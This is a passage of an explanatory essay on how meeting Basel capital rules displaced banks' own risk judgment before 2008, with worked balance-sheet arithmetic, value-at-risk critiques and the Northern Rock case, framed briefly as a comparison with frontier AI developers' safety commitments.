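# How meeting the rules replaced judging risk in banks before 2008, and whether frontier AI developers face the same danger

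## What bank rules required, and what it means to mistake compliance for safety

Bank capital rules limit how much a bank can rely on borrowed money. They require a minimum share of its funding to be capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Bank supervisors from a group of rich countries agreed on the first international minimum in 1988, in an accord known as Basel I after the Swiss city where they met. Basel II followed in 2004 and let approved banks use their own statistical models to help calculate how much capital they needed. In 2007 and 2008, several banks that met the minimum failed or needed rescue. One explanation that became common afterwards was that banks and their supervisors had come to treat meeting the rules as proof that a bank was safe.

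When a firm lets compliance with outside requirements replace its own judgment of its risks, critics usually call it box-ticking, but "substitution" is more exact. Two official British inquiries examined the failures. *The Turner Review*, published in March 2009, examined the causes of the crisis and recommended changes in regulation and supervision. The Chancellor of the Exchequer had requested it from Adair Turner, chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's bank supervisor. The Prime Minister asked the banker David Walker to examine how UK banks were governed, including how well their boards managed risk, and his final report, *A review of corporate governance in UK banks and other financial industry entities*, appeared in November 2009. The companies that train the most capable AI models publish their own safety commitments and let outside organisations test their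 systems. The question is whether meeting those commitments and passing those tests could replace the companies' own judgment of the danger in the same way.

### Losses and withdrawals

A bank can fail because its losses exhaust its capital, or because the people who fund it want their money back faster than it can pay. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, explains both with simplified balance sheets. An invented bank with £100 of assets is enough to show the arithmetic.

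| What the bank owns | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | £10 | 0% | £0 |
| Mortgages | £60 | 50% | £30 |
| Loans to companies | £30 | 100% | £30 |
| Total | £100 | | £60 |

Of the £100, £60 came from household deposits, £15 from long-term bonds, £20 from short-term loans by other financial firms, and £5 from capital. Capital is a source of funding, and the bank has lent that £5 out along with everything else. Farag and colleagues warn against the common phrase "holding" capital, which makes it sound like a pile of money in a vault.

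Suppose £6 of the mortgages go bad and the bank recovers nothing from them. Its assets fall to £94 but it still owes £95, so it is insolvent. If the loss had been £4, capital would have fallen to £1 and the bank could still have covered everything it owed.

The interest a bank charges should cover its ordinary losses. In the primer's example, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default. If it charges every borrower slightly more than 5% interest, it can expect to break even. Capital is there to absorb losses beyond the expected ones, which are hard to forecast. House prices may fall further than they have on record, or many borrowers may default at the same time. Any minimum capital requirement therefore depends on someone's estimate of how large those losses could be.

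The other kind of failure can happen without any bad loans. Suppose the financial firms that lent the bank £20 decline to renew that lending. The bank has £10 in cash, and its mortgages will repay it over decades, so it has to sell loans quickly to raise the other £10. If buyers will pay only 60p in the pound, it must sell nearly £17 of loans at a loss of almost £7. That is more than its capital, so the shortage of cash has made the bank insolvent. Doubts about capital can also cause a shortage of cash, because creditors who doubt that a bank can absorb its losses have a reason to withdraw their money before others do.

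Capital rules deal mainly with losses. The Basel minimum before the crisis was capital equal to 8% of risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's assets after multiplying each by a percentage that stands for its riskiness. The weights for mortgages and company loans in the table are the Basel I weights, as the FSA sets them out. The invented bank has £60 of risk-weighted assets, 8% of that is £4.80, and so its £5 of capital passes, with a ratio of 8.3%. (Real banks could also count some long-dated debt towards the total.)

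Leverage is total assets divided by capital, with no risk weights, which here comes to 20. Regulators often quote the inverse, capital over assets, which is 5%. The weighted and unweighted measures can differ widely. A bank that lent only to companies would need £8 of capital for every £100 of loans, a leverage of 12.5. One that made only mortgages would need £4, a leverage of 25. Both would exactly meet the requirement, but a loss of 5% on all assets would wipe out the mortgage lender's capital and not the company lender's. The two are equally safe only if mortgages really do lose half as much as company loans in a bad year. The weighted ratio can't be used to check this, because the assumption is built into the weights.

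This arithmetic also doesn't depend on who funds the bank. The invented bank could replace its bonds and half its deposits with overnight borrowing, and its capital ratio would still be 8.3%. According to *The Liquidity Coverage Ratio a decade on* (Doerr and Drehmann, 2026), international standards did little about this before the crisis. The 14 principles on liquidity that the Basel standard-setters issued in 2000 were voluntary, and the first global requirements came only with Basel III, the post-crisis revision of 2010. Part of the difficulty was technical. The FSA argued that banks' sources of liquidity (cash, or assets they can quickly turn into cash) had become too varied for one or two standard ratios to measure liquidity the way the capital ratio measures solvency.

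In *Basel III* (2013), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote that many banks got into difficulty early in the crisis "despite adequate capital levels", because they had not managed their liquidity prudently. Capital helps against withdrawals only indirectly, by giving creditors a reason to stay, and a board can learn very little about next week's funding from a passing capital ratio.

### Who was responsible for what

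The Basel Committee, whose members are central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards. Its *Charter* states that its decisions have no legal force, and the committee relies on its members to put the standards into national law. The standards are minimums, and any country may demand more.

National supervisors apply the rules to individual banks, and in the UK the supervisor was the FSA until 2013. Under Basel II, a supervisor checked that each bank met the minimum capital ratio. It also reviewed the bank's own assessment of whether its capital matched its risks, and could require extra capital for risks the formula had missed. A supervisor that enforced only the minimum was therefore applying only part of the framework.

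Within a bank, the board of directors is responsible for overall risk. Walker described its duty as ensuring that the bank identifies its risks promptly, controls them, and chooses a strategy that fits the amount of risk the board has decided to accept. The risk function, usually led by a chief risk officer, assesses risks day to day and is supposed to be independent of the lenders and traders who take them.

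Compliance staff have a different job, checking whether the bank is obeying the rules, though outsiders easily confuse the two. The Basel Committee's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) defines compliance risk as the risk of legal or regulatory sanctions, financial loss or damage to reputation from breaking laws, rules or codes of conduct. Its examples include conflicts of interest, unfair treatment of customers and money laundering. A bank that lends lawfully to people who will never repay has little compliance risk but faces serious losses. In the same guidance, the Committee also told banks to observe the spirit of the law as well as the letter, so official doctrine before the crisis did not recommend box-ticking.

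None of the committee's examples is a capital rule. Calculating capital, especially with a bank's own models, requires people who understand how loans go bad, and a risk function needs the same people. Critics who complain that "compliance" absorbed the banks' effort may mean work done outside the compliance department.

Internal audit reviews the compliance staff and tests whether the bank's risk controls work as the board intended. The board's audit committee oversees this work and the accounts. Walker called that oversight essentially backward-looking, because it mostly concerns whether managers have carried out policies the board has already set. In many banks, the same committee also had to look ahead to new risks.

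### What "box-ticking" can mean

To accuse a bank of box-ticking is to make three claims at once, about attention, evidence and aim. Any one of them could be true while the other two were false, and each needs its own kind of proof.

The attention claim is that compliance work took time away from work on risk. For example, analysts who might have asked what would happen if short-term lenders left could have spent two years building models for Basel II instead. The FSA made this kind of complaint about both itself and the banks. Budgets, staffing records and board agendas could support the claim if they showed time being shifted from risk to compliance. The claim would fail for a bank that hired extra people to do the regulatory work and kept its risk staff working on risk. It would also fail where risk staff reported the danger and their superiors overruled them, because that bank had paid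 attention to the risk. One complication is that the same work can serve both purposes. A team that models mortgage defaults to satisfy a supervisor may learn something about the bank's mortgages.

The evidence claim is that people took meeting a requirement as proof of safety. For example, a director might ask whether the bank could survive a fall in house prices, hear that the capital ratio is above the minimum, and ask nothing further. People can make this mistake without being overworked or cynical. Supervisors can make a similar mistake about banks. By its own account, the FSA assumed before the crisis that boards would balance risk and return sensibly if they had the right systems, procedures and skilled people. If the board also treats the supervisor's acceptance as assurance, each relies on the other, and neither may have examined the loans closely.

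In its submission to Walker, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales mentioned the danger of "too much reliance on risk assessments made by regulators". This warning falls well short of showing that any board had relied on them too much. Minutes in which directors or supervisors settled a question about risk by pointing to the capital ratio would be better evidence. The claim would be weaker if managers had read internal estimates showing large risks and accepted those risks anyway. It would also be weaker if lenders with no capital requirement to meet were equally confident, because their error must have had another source.

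The claim about aims is that the bank set out to satisfy the rule with as little capital as possible. Since Basel I put the same weight on every mortgage, a bank with that aim would favour the riskier ones, which paid more interest and needed no more capital. Walker put this cautiously, writing that "some bank boards may have seen" the oversight of risk as a compliance task, essentially a matter of meeting capital requirements with the least possible constraint on leverage.

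Banks' accounts would support the claim that they aimed to meet the rules rather than judge risk if they showed assets moving into categories with low risk weights or into separate legal entities while leverage rose and the reported capital ratio stayed the same. One such entity was the structured investment vehicle, a company, often sponsored by a bank, that held long-term assets off the bank's balance sheet and funded them with short-term borrowing. The FSA called these vehicles a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging business to escape a requirement. However, it did not think arbitrage explained most of the crisis, and put more emphasis on rules that had required too little capital for trading and given too little weight to liquidity.

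The FSA noted in March 2009 that almost all major international banks had capital ratios well above the minimum. If banks had chosen to keep that much extra capital, it would be evidence that they did not mistake compliance for safety. But governments had already put capital into some banks by then, and a surplus over the minimum means less if the risk weights understate the risks.

The aim claim also fits awkwardly with the evidence claim. A treasurer who moves assets into a separate company to shrink the capital requirement, while the bank remains exposed to losses on them, knows the risk is still there, and so has not mistaken the ratio for safety. Both claims can still be true of one bank if the treasurer understands the manoeuvre and the directors see only the improved ratio. The remedies also differ, because better information might help the directors but would not stop managers who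 understood the risk and wanted the leverage.

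## 1988 to 2006: Capital rules become the banks' measure of their own risk

Basel I, set out in the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), was a short agreement with coarse categories. It gave everything a bank could own one of five risk weights, from 0% to 100%. The government debt of rich countries usually had a weight of 0%, and short-term loans to other banks had a weight of 20%. Mortgages got half the weight of company loans because they had "a very low record of loss in most countries". International banks had until the end of 1992 to reach the 8% minimum.

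At least half of a bank's capital had to be shareholders' money and disclosed reserves. The rest could include subordinated debt, bonds whose holders rank behind the bank's other creditors. The Committee admitted that such bonds cannot absorb losses unless the bank goes into liquidation, and it limited them to half the amount of shareholders' money and disclosed reserves, or at most a third of the total. A bank therefore needed capital equal to 4% of its mortgage loans (8% of half their value), but the part that could absorb losses while the bank was still operating might be only about 2.7%.

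The Committee preferred risk weights to a simpler limit on leverage because weights allowed fairer comparisons between countries and could cover promises to lend that don't yet appear on a balance sheet. A leverage limit would also have discouraged banks from holding safe, liquid assets, since these would have needed as much capital as risky loans.

The same document warns that capital ratios "judged in isolation, may provide a misleading guide to relative strength", and it tells banks not to treat the weights as a substitute for commercial judgement when pricing assets. So in 1988 the accord itself cautioned banks and supervisors against taking a passing ratio as proof of safety. But a director looking at a capital ratio in a board paper would see the ratio without those warnings.

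### Keeping the risk and shedding the requirement

Coarse risk weights give a bank a reason to choose assets by how the rules treat them. Under Basel I, a loan to a strong company and a loan to a shaky one both required £8 of capital per £100. Suppose £100 lent to the strong company earns the bank £1 a year after funding costs, and £100 lent to the shaky one earns £3. The return on required capital is then 12.5% on the strong loan and 37.5% on the shaky one, before any defaults. In the simplest form of regulatory capital arbitrage, a bank sells its strong loans and replaces them with shaky ones, which makes it look more profitable while its capital ratio stays the same.

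Securitisation gave banks more elaborate ways to reduce their required capital while keeping most of the risk. A bank sells a pool of loans to a separate company, which pays for them by issuing bonds to investors. Suppose the pool contains £100m of company loans, for which Basel I required £8m of capital. Investors buy £98m of the bonds, and the bank keeps a £2m claim that is repaid last, so it bears the first £2m of losses. If the loans will probably lose about £1m and almost certainly no more than £2m, the bank still bears nearly all the risk it had before. Even if its supervisor requires capital for the full £2m, the requirement has fallen by three quarters.

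This is sometimes justified. If £100m of loans cannot lose more than £2m, then £8m was too much capital for them, and the bank has corrected a mistake in the rule. But banks have most reason to move the loans for which the rule requires too much capital. That leaves them with the loans for which it requires too little, and meeting the 8% minimum becomes a weaker sign that a bank has enough capital.

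A third technique relied on how the rules treated promises to lend. Under Basel I, a commitment lasting more than a year counted at half its value, while a shorter one counted at zero, because the Committee thought short commitments generally carried little risk. A £100m credit line to a company therefore needed £4m of capital if it ran for thirteen months and nothing if it ran for eleven. Banks gave lines of this kind to structured investment vehicles and similar entities called conduits, promising to provide funding if the vehicles' short-term lenders left. The FSA found that these promises, along with worries about their reputations, led many banks to take the assets back onto their own balance sheets during the crisis. Their measured leverage then rose sharply, because neither the plain nor the risk-weighted measures had previously included the vehicles.

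Regulators knew about this well before 2007. A Basel Committee research group (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues) reviewed the evidence on whether banks had weakened the effect of the 1988 rules, either by moving to riskier assets with the same risk weight or through capital arbitrage. In 2000, David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist and member of the group, published an article on the main arbitrage techniques.

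Economists often explain what happened to the weights with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The Open Risk Manual's *Goodhart's Law* entry gives two versions. One is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

The mortgage weight shows how this can happen without anyone cheating. The Committee based the 50% weight on losses from loans made before the weight could influence whom banks lent to. Once a mortgage needed half the capital of a company loan, a bank short of capital had a reason to make more mortgages, including some it would once have refused. The past losses then no longer reflected the people who were borrowing, partly because of the rule based on those losses. This does not show how much of the later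 deterioration in mortgage lending the weight caused, since low interest rates and rising house prices also encouraged it.

### The banks' own models enter the rules

Basel I dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers would fail to repay. Large banks also owned securities that could lose value overnight, and in 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for that risk. Banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee agreed, and its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the conditions for using them.

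The models estimated value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a stated probability. Take a bank with £50bn of securities. Its analysts work out what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of the past 250 trading days. They rank the results and look for the loss that only the worst 1% of days exceeded. Say it is £20m, which is the bank's one-day value at risk at 99%. (Other banks fitted a bell curve to the same history and read the figure off the curve.)

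The rules required banks to estimate the loss over ten days, which they could do by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. In this example, that gives £63m. The capital requirement was the previous day's value at risk or three times the average of the past sixty days, whichever was higher. A bank whose estimate had been steady at £63m would therefore need about £190m of capital. The supervisor could raise the multiplier if the model's past estimates compared badly with actual results.

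So the bank needs £190m of capital for £50bn of securities. If the securities fall in value by more than 0.38%, the loss is bigger than the requirement.

Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough not to need one. The Committee's answer anticipated most of the criticism that came after 2008. It said that extreme price movements are more common than a bell curve implies, that the past is not always a good guide because volatility can change abruptly, and that models can't adequately capture exceptional events. It also recognized that a short history could produce a very low estimate of risk if the period happened to be calm. It still set a minimum of one year, partly because estimates based on a longer history respond slowly when markets change.

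The multiplier was a reasonable way to cover risks the models missed, but the amount of capital it added depended on the risk they estimated. When markets were calm and estimated risk halved, the allowance for everything outside the models halved too.

The Committee was more cautious about specific risk, the risk that one issuer's securities lose value because of trouble at that issuer, such as a default. Banks had given it little evidence that their models captured this risk for bonds. It therefore required a bank that modelled specific risk to hold at least half the capital that the standard formula required for that risk. The Committee revised the amendment in September 1997, before the deadline for applying it, and Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 24 A* records that the revision removed this minimum.

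A bank could now reduce its capital requirement by moving assets from its banking book, which contains loans it means to keep, to its trading book, which contains assets it means to sell. Suppose it owns £100m of a company's bonds. In the banking book, they require £8m of capital. In the trading book, if their price has been stable enough that the one-day value at risk is only £100,000, the same arithmetic gives a requirement of about £950,000, even though the company is no less likely to default. The bank had to show that it meant to trade the assets, but securitisation had turned large quantities of ordinary loans into securities that it could plausibly trade.

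### How little capital the trading book needed

The FSA published figures for four unnamed banks in 2007 that show how far this went.

| | Market-risk capital as a share of trading assets | Trading assets as a share of all assets | Market-risk capital as a share of total required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 0.4% | 34% | 11% |
| Bank 2 | 0.4% | 28% | 7% |
| Bank 3 | 0.1% | 57% | 4% |
| Bank 4 | 1.1% | 27% | 7% |

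Over half of Bank 3's assets were in its trading book, but they accounted for 4% of its required capital. The bank was required to hold about £1 of capital for every £1,000 of trading assets.

The three columns also allow a rough estimate of each bank's total capital requirement. Bank 1's market-risk capital was 0.4% of 34% of its assets, or about 0.14% of all its assets. That was 11% of its total required capital, which was therefore about 1.2% of its assets. The same calculation gives about 1.6% for Bank 2, 1.4% for Bank 3 and 4% for Bank 4. These figures are approximate, particularly for Bank 3, because the published percentages are rounded. Even so, Banks 1, 2 and 3 could apparently have met the international minimum with leverage of 60 or more.

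Some of this has an innocent explanation, because trading assets are a gross figure, and a bank that owns a bond and has also bet against it may lose very little on the pair. A good model of a well-hedged portfolio would produce a low requirement relative to gross assets, but so would a bad model of a badly hedged one, and the table doesn't show which of these a bank had.

The trend in leverage is more worrying. From about 2003, total assets rose sharply relative to shareholders' money at many commercial and investment banks. The FSA noted that neither risk-weighted assets relative to capital nor value at risk relative to shareholders' money showed such a rise, and it considered these risk-adjusted measures wrong. It also pointed out that banks' measured leverage had not climbed steadily for twenty years, though people sometimes assume it had. Much of the longer build-up was in off-balance-sheet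 vehicles and in the securities themselves.

A security can have leverage built into it. For example, a pool of loans might back several classes of bond, one of which absorbs all losses between 3% and 6% of the pool. The owners of that class lose nothing if the pool loses 3%, but everything if it loses 6%. A bank that bought the class with borrowed money added its own leverage to the security's, yet its model would have shown little risk if the bonds had traded at steady prices for a year.

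### What value at risk left out

The FSA had three main complaints about the method, two of them statistical. The first was that a year of data is too short. If the year was quiet, estimated risk is low, and traders take larger positions. Their buying keeps markets liquid and prices steady, which lowers the next estimate. Once confidence breaks, volatility rises and the process reverses.

The bell curve adds to the problem because its tails are thin, meaning that it gives extreme price moves very low probabilities. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said in 2007 that his bank was seeing price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If prices followed a bell curve, even one such day would be extremely unlikely in the history of the universe. An article on the economics site VoxEU concluded, more sensibly, that Goldman had grossly underestimated its standard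 deviation.

The FSA also complained that each bank's model treated the market as unaffected by the bank's own actions, a flaw that a better curve wouldn't have fixed. Seven academics, including Charles Goodhart, had made this argument in May 2001 in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001), when Basel II was still a draft. They contrasted the models with weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. A forecast of high volatility can lead many banks to sell at the same moment, and the selling creates the volatility.

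One of their examples came from the currency market. In the summer of 1998, banks and hedge funds were borrowing yen to buy dollar assets, because American interest rates were higher and almost everyone expected the dollar to keep rising. After Russia defaulted in August, the dollar weakened. Too many investors held the same position and tried to exit at once, and over two days in October the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112. Data from the preceding calm contained very little information about such a fall. A bank that sells alone can assume that someone will buy. A rule that makes all banks measure risk in similar ways, and sell when the measure rises, removes some of the buyers. In the simulations that Daníelsson and colleagues cited, regulation based on value at risk could cause a market collapse that would not otherwise have happened.

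They also objected that value at risk does not measure how large the losses are on the worst days. If a portfolio's value at risk is $1m, the largest possible loss might be $1.1m or $100m. This matters more when the figure determines a capital requirement, because a bank can then lower the requirement by arranging for its losses to fall beyond the cut-off. Suppose a bank sells insurance that pays out £100m with a probability of 0.7%. At 99% confidence, its value at risk from that contract is zero. If it sells a second, unrelated contract on the same terms, the chance that at least one pays out is about 1.4%, and its value at risk rises to £100m. Two contracts that each look riskless therefore look dangerous when combined, although spreading bets is supposed to reduce risk. A trader who wanted to keep value at risk low could stop after the first contract, or make the payouts rarer and larger.

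The 99% standard was an odd choice for a rule meant to prevent bank failures. A one-day-in-a-hundred loss occurs two or three times a year, whereas the crises regulators worry about come decades apart. Daníelsson and colleagues also noted that the one-year minimum for data had in practice become the maximum, and that common methods could give estimates for the same asset that differed by a factor of about five.

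The FSA thought the mathematics was also so complex that boards and senior managers found it harder to judge the risks their banks were taking. The result was "not containing risk, but providing false assurance" that they could safely ignore plainer signs of danger, such as rapid growth in lending and balance sheets.

This is close to a description of substitution, but banks themselves developed value at risk in the early 1990s, adopted it as their standard, and then asked the Committee to accept it for regulation. A trader in 2005 who trusted a value-at-risk figure was trusting the industry's own judgment, which regulators had endorsed. The endorsement may have made the figure harder to question, but many banks would probably have used the same models and made the same mistake without any capital rule. Confidence was high outside banking too. The FSA quotes an April 2006 report in which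 the International Monetary Fund, which had no capital requirement to meet, argued that spreading credit risk among more investors had made the financial system more resilient.

### Basel II and the use test

Basel II extended the reliance on banks' own estimates from trading to lending. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006), which compiles the 2004 agreement with earlier rules, divides the framework into three "pillars". The first is the minimum capital requirement, still 8% of risk-weighted assets. The second is the supervisor's review of each bank, and the third is public disclosure, so that investors can judge the bank for themselves.

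Under the first pillar, an approved bank could replace the fixed weights for loans with weights based on its internal ratings of borrowers. The calculation starts from three quantities:

- The probability of default is the chance that a borrower stops paying within a year.
- The loss given default is the share of the loan that the bank then fails to recover.
- The exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes at that point.

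The expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss given default and the size of the loan. For a £200,000 loan with a default probability of 0.4% and a loss given default of 25%, the expected loss is £200 a year.

Capital is there for losses beyond the expected ones, so the Committee supplied a formula that turns the bank's estimates into the loss in a very bad year, one that should occur only once in a thousand. For mortgages, the capital needed per pound of lending is

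K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √0.15 × G(0.999)) / √0.85] − PD × LGD

Here PD is the probability of default and LGD is the loss given default. N is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G does the reverse. The 0.15 represents how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The expression in square brackets converts the ordinary default rate into the default rate in the very bad year, and the last term subtracts the expected loss, which the bank should already have covered. Banks put their own estimates into the same formula, but the Committee did not let them use their full models of credit risk.

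The Basel Committee also tried to prevent banks from treating internal ratings as paperwork. It expected supervisors to treat compliance with the conditions for using these ratings as a means of ensuring that the estimates were sound, and "not as an end in itself". Bank staff had to look for relevant information that a model left out. Under the use test, the Committee refused to accept ratings that existed only to satisfy the regulator. The estimates had to play an essential role in approving loans, managing risk, allocating capital and governing the bank. A bank needed three years' experience of using such ratings before it could qualify.

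The use test was a sensible defence against box-ticking, since a bank that relies on a number to make loans has a reason to get it right. But it also weakened a useful check. If a bank judges its risks separately from its regulatory calculation, a large gap between the two results is a warning. The use test pushed banks to use the same estimates for both, although they could use different ones if they documented the differences and justified them to the supervisor. The Committee also made internal ratings an essential part of the reports that went to the board, so a director who wanted a second opinion on the capital ratio would often have been given one based on the same estimates.

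The stress tests were of limited help. Banks had to consider how a downturn would affect their capital requirement, but the Committee said it was not asking for worst-case scenarios. The test had to cover at least a mild recession, such as two consecutive quarters of zero growth.

### One book of mortgages under two rules

Two hypothetical banks each have £100bn of mortgages and exactly the minimum capital, all of it shareholders' money. One uses Basel I's fixed weight of 50%. The other has permission to use its own estimates, which give a weight of 15%.

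| | Fixed weight | Modelled weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | £100bn | £100bn |
| Risk weight | 50% | 15% |
| Risk-weighted assets | £50bn | £15bn |
| Required capital | £4bn | £1.2bn |
| Leverage | 25 | 83 |
| Capital after a 2% loss | £2bn | −£0.8bn |

Both banks meet the requirement, but if the loans then lose 2% of their value, the bank with the fixed weight loses half its capital. It falls below the minimum and will need to raise money, but it can still pay everyone it owes. The bank with the modelled weight is insolvent.

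A weight of 15% is not an extreme case. In *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, an annex to Basel II, a mortgage with a loss given default of 25% has a weight of 11.83% if the probability of default is 0.25%, and 16.64% if it is 0.40%. To get 15%, the bank needs to estimate a default probability of about 0.35%. (The Committee added 6% to modelled weights across the board, which would raise the £1.2bn to about £1.27bn.)

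The bank is relying on the formula's estimate that a 0.35% default rate rises to about 5.2% in a one-in-a-thousand year. If the bank loses a quarter of each defaulted loan, it loses 1.3% of the book in that year, and after subtracting the expected loss it needs capital of 1.2%. A loss of 2% would take an 8% default rate, or a 5% default rate in a housing market so weak that the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan.

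If the estimates are right, such a year is extremely rare and the bank with £1.2bn is safe enough. But its safety depends heavily on those estimates, and no lender has anything like a thousand years of mortgage records to check them against. Lowering the estimated default rate from 4 borrowers in 1,000 to 2.5 cuts the capital requirement by almost 30%. An analyst could make that change in good faith after a few good years for house prices. A bank that wanted a lower requirement could also get it by selecting favourable data, and economists have since looked for signs of this in the risk weights banks reported.

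Basel II can be at most partly to blame, because most of the leverage described above built up under Basel I and the 1996 amendment. Banks could begin using Basel II at the end of 2006, and its most advanced methods a year later, after the crisis had started. Basel II could have affected behaviour earlier if banks expanded because they expected lower requirements, but showing this would require evidence from individual banks.

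### Whether a cruder rule would have been safer

Critics had warned about the direction of Basel II while there was still time to change it. Ward (2002), in *The Supervisory Approach*, described a shift in official thinking from crude rules towards banks' own estimates of risk, with supervisors paying more attention to a bank's systems and controls. Regulators had turned to judgment, largely the banks' own, because they knew that rules are easy to evade and go out of date. Daníelsson and colleagues ended their introduction with the plea "Reconsider before it is too late." They welcomed the larger role for supervisors, but worried that banks could hire far more statisticians than could the supervisors who were supposed to check their models. They also expected capital requirements to fall in booms and rise in recessions, so that banks would lend too much and then too little.

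Even these critics accepted that capital should have some connection with risk, and they credited the Basel II draft with fixing some of the main defects of the 1988 accord. Two years later, Danielsson (2003) still called risk-sensitive capital "intuitively appealing", but argued that Basel II's version might make banks and the whole system riskier.

Defenders of risk weights argue that requiring the same capital for every asset encourages banks to hold the riskiest ones. Suppose every asset needs £4 of capital per £100. A government bond that earns £0.20 a year after funding costs returns 5% on that capital, and a loan to a shaky company that earns £3 returns 75%. A bank under pressure from its shareholders will sell the bonds and make the loans. Basel I had this fault within each of its risk categories, and a leverage limit would have it across the whole balance sheet. Jaime Caruana, who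 chaired the Basel Committee, also insisted in 2004 that Basel II was about much more than minimum ratios, according to *Recalibration of Basel II announced in final document*. On his account, supervisors and investors would catch risks that the formula missed.

The defence is right about incentives, but it only works if the weights rank assets roughly in order of risk. If a dangerous asset has a low weight, all banks have an incentive to buy it at the same time. Managers who seek out risk under a flat requirement know they are taking it, but under a mistaken weight a bank can build up the same risk while every report to its board describes the portfolio as low-risk. The mistaken weight therefore seems worse if the danger is that meeting the rules replaces judging risk.

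Basel II left countries free to add a leverage limit to the risk-weighted minimum, and the Committee cited uncertainty in measuring risk as a reason to do so. *Minimum capital requirements and the design of the new Basel Accord* (2001) went further and proposed a legal minimum that took no account of risk. Each bank would set its own higher, risk-sensitive target, and healthy banks with good risk management would get a generous reduction in the minimum. A bank that met the minimum would still have had to work out how much capital it needed.

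## 2007 and 2008: Four banks that met the requirements and failed

On 29 June 2007 the FSA gave Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in the north-east of England, permission to use its own estimates of risk under Basel II. The weight on its mortgages fell from 50% to about 15%, much like that of the invented bank in the example above. Eleven weeks later Northern Rock needed an emergency loan from the Bank of England, and its customers were queuing in the street to take out their savings.

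Northern Rock, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), HBOS and the Swiss bank UBS all reported more capital than the international minimum shortly before they got into trouble. The British government nationalised Northern Rock and took a majority stake in RBS, a rival took over HBOS, and UBS survived with help from the Swiss state.

### Northern Rock had good loans and fragile funding

Until 1997 Northern Rock was a building society, a lender owned by its savers and borrowers. It then became a bank with shareholders, and its assets grew from £15.8bn to £101bn in nine years. Its lending stayed fairly conventional. According to its directors, the share of its borrowers who were behind on their payments was less than half the industry average.

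Savers and other retail customers supplied 63% of the funding in 1997 but only 22% by the end of 2006. By then securitised mortgages supplied another 40%, and most of the rest came from other borrowing in financial markets. About half of that other borrowing was due for repayment within a year.

Northern Rock had to sell new securitisation bonds to replace many of its old ones. The mortgages backing the bonds ran for decades, which can make securitisation look like permanent funding, but the bonds themselves came due at different dates, some quite soon. By the end of 2007 the bank had issued about £72bn of these bonds and repaid some £24bn. To save on costs, it sold them in a few large batches a year, and it planned to sell the next, worth about £5bn, in mid-September 2007.

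The law on building societies would have forbidden this mix of funding. As a bank, Northern Rock faced a weaker rule, which required enough liquid assets to get through the first week of a crisis without new wholesale funding (borrowing from financial firms and investors rather than savers). The rule was meant to give the authorities time to work out what to do. Matt Ridley, the chairman, later told MPs that the bank had come very well through the market disruption after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That disruption, however, had lasted only days.

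The directors knew that their funding carried a risk. In April 2007 the Bank of England warned that banks' growing use of wholesale funding could cause trouble if markets became less liquid, and Ridley said the warning had influenced the board. Northern Rock looked for more retail deposits and added £2.3bn to its liquidity by the end of June. It also increased its lending by £10.7bn, or more than 12%, in the first half of the year.

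Meanwhile, Northern Rock was waiting for the FSA's decision on its models. Earlier in the year it had told investors that it expected to benefit greatly from Basel II and would prefer to pay out the spare capital in dividends, according to MPA's *Northern Rock reveals strong Q1 trading*. Adam Applegarth, the chief executive, said FSA permission would let "the next stage of our strategic development" begin, according to MPA's *Rising rates blamed for profit warnings*. The same article reports that the bank expected to miss its annual targets.

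Northern Rock published its half-year results on 25 July, and the blog post *Northern Rock* (2007) reproduces the main passages. The move to Basel II cut the bank's risk-weighted assets from £33.9bn to £18.9bn. At 8%, the minimum capital requirement fell from about £2.7bn to £1.5bn, though the FSA could ask for more. The bank raised its interim dividend by 30.3%, to 14.2p a share. It also planned to return a further £300m to £400m to shareholders over the next few years and to sell assets that required a lot of capital. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* confirms the size of the dividend increase and the plan to buy back shares.

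Even under Basel I, the older rules, Northern Rock must have needed little or no capital for a good part of its mortgages, presumably because it had securitised them. It had about £87bn of mortgages at the end of 2006, but at a weight of 50%, £33.9bn of risk-weighted assets can account for at most £68bn.

### What the approval covered

Applegarth told MPs that Northern Rock could pay the dividend because its loans were good, so they had a lower risk weight and needed less capital. This is a coherent argument about mortgage losses, but the danger to Northern Rock was that its lenders would stop lending to it.

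The directors expected the quality of the loans to protect the bank's funding. They thought low-risk British mortgages would stay easier to fund than American subprime mortgages if investors became nervous. FSA approval of the credit models could strengthen the directors' confidence in the loans, but it gave them no information about whether investors would keep buying the bonds.

The bank did consider liquidity. Derek Wanless, a non-executive director, told MPs that the board had signed off 20 stress scenarios, including 15 that involved liquidity and two that involved particular trouble with securitisation. None had all the bank's funding markets closing at once and staying closed. The FSA reviewed the scenarios in May as part of the approval process, but told the bank only in July, after granting the approval, that it was unhappy with them. Hector Sants, then the FSA's chief executive,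 said the FSA had asked for further tests of liquidity, but Applegarth remembered a request that was mainly about credit, such as a 40% fall in house prices.

Countrywide, an American mortgage lender, had paid banks for years to promise it credit in an emergency, and on 17 August 2007 it drew $11.5bn of that credit. Northern Rock had much less of this cover for its size, because Applegarth thought its sources of funding were more varied. Countrywide still failed later, but the credit gave it more time.

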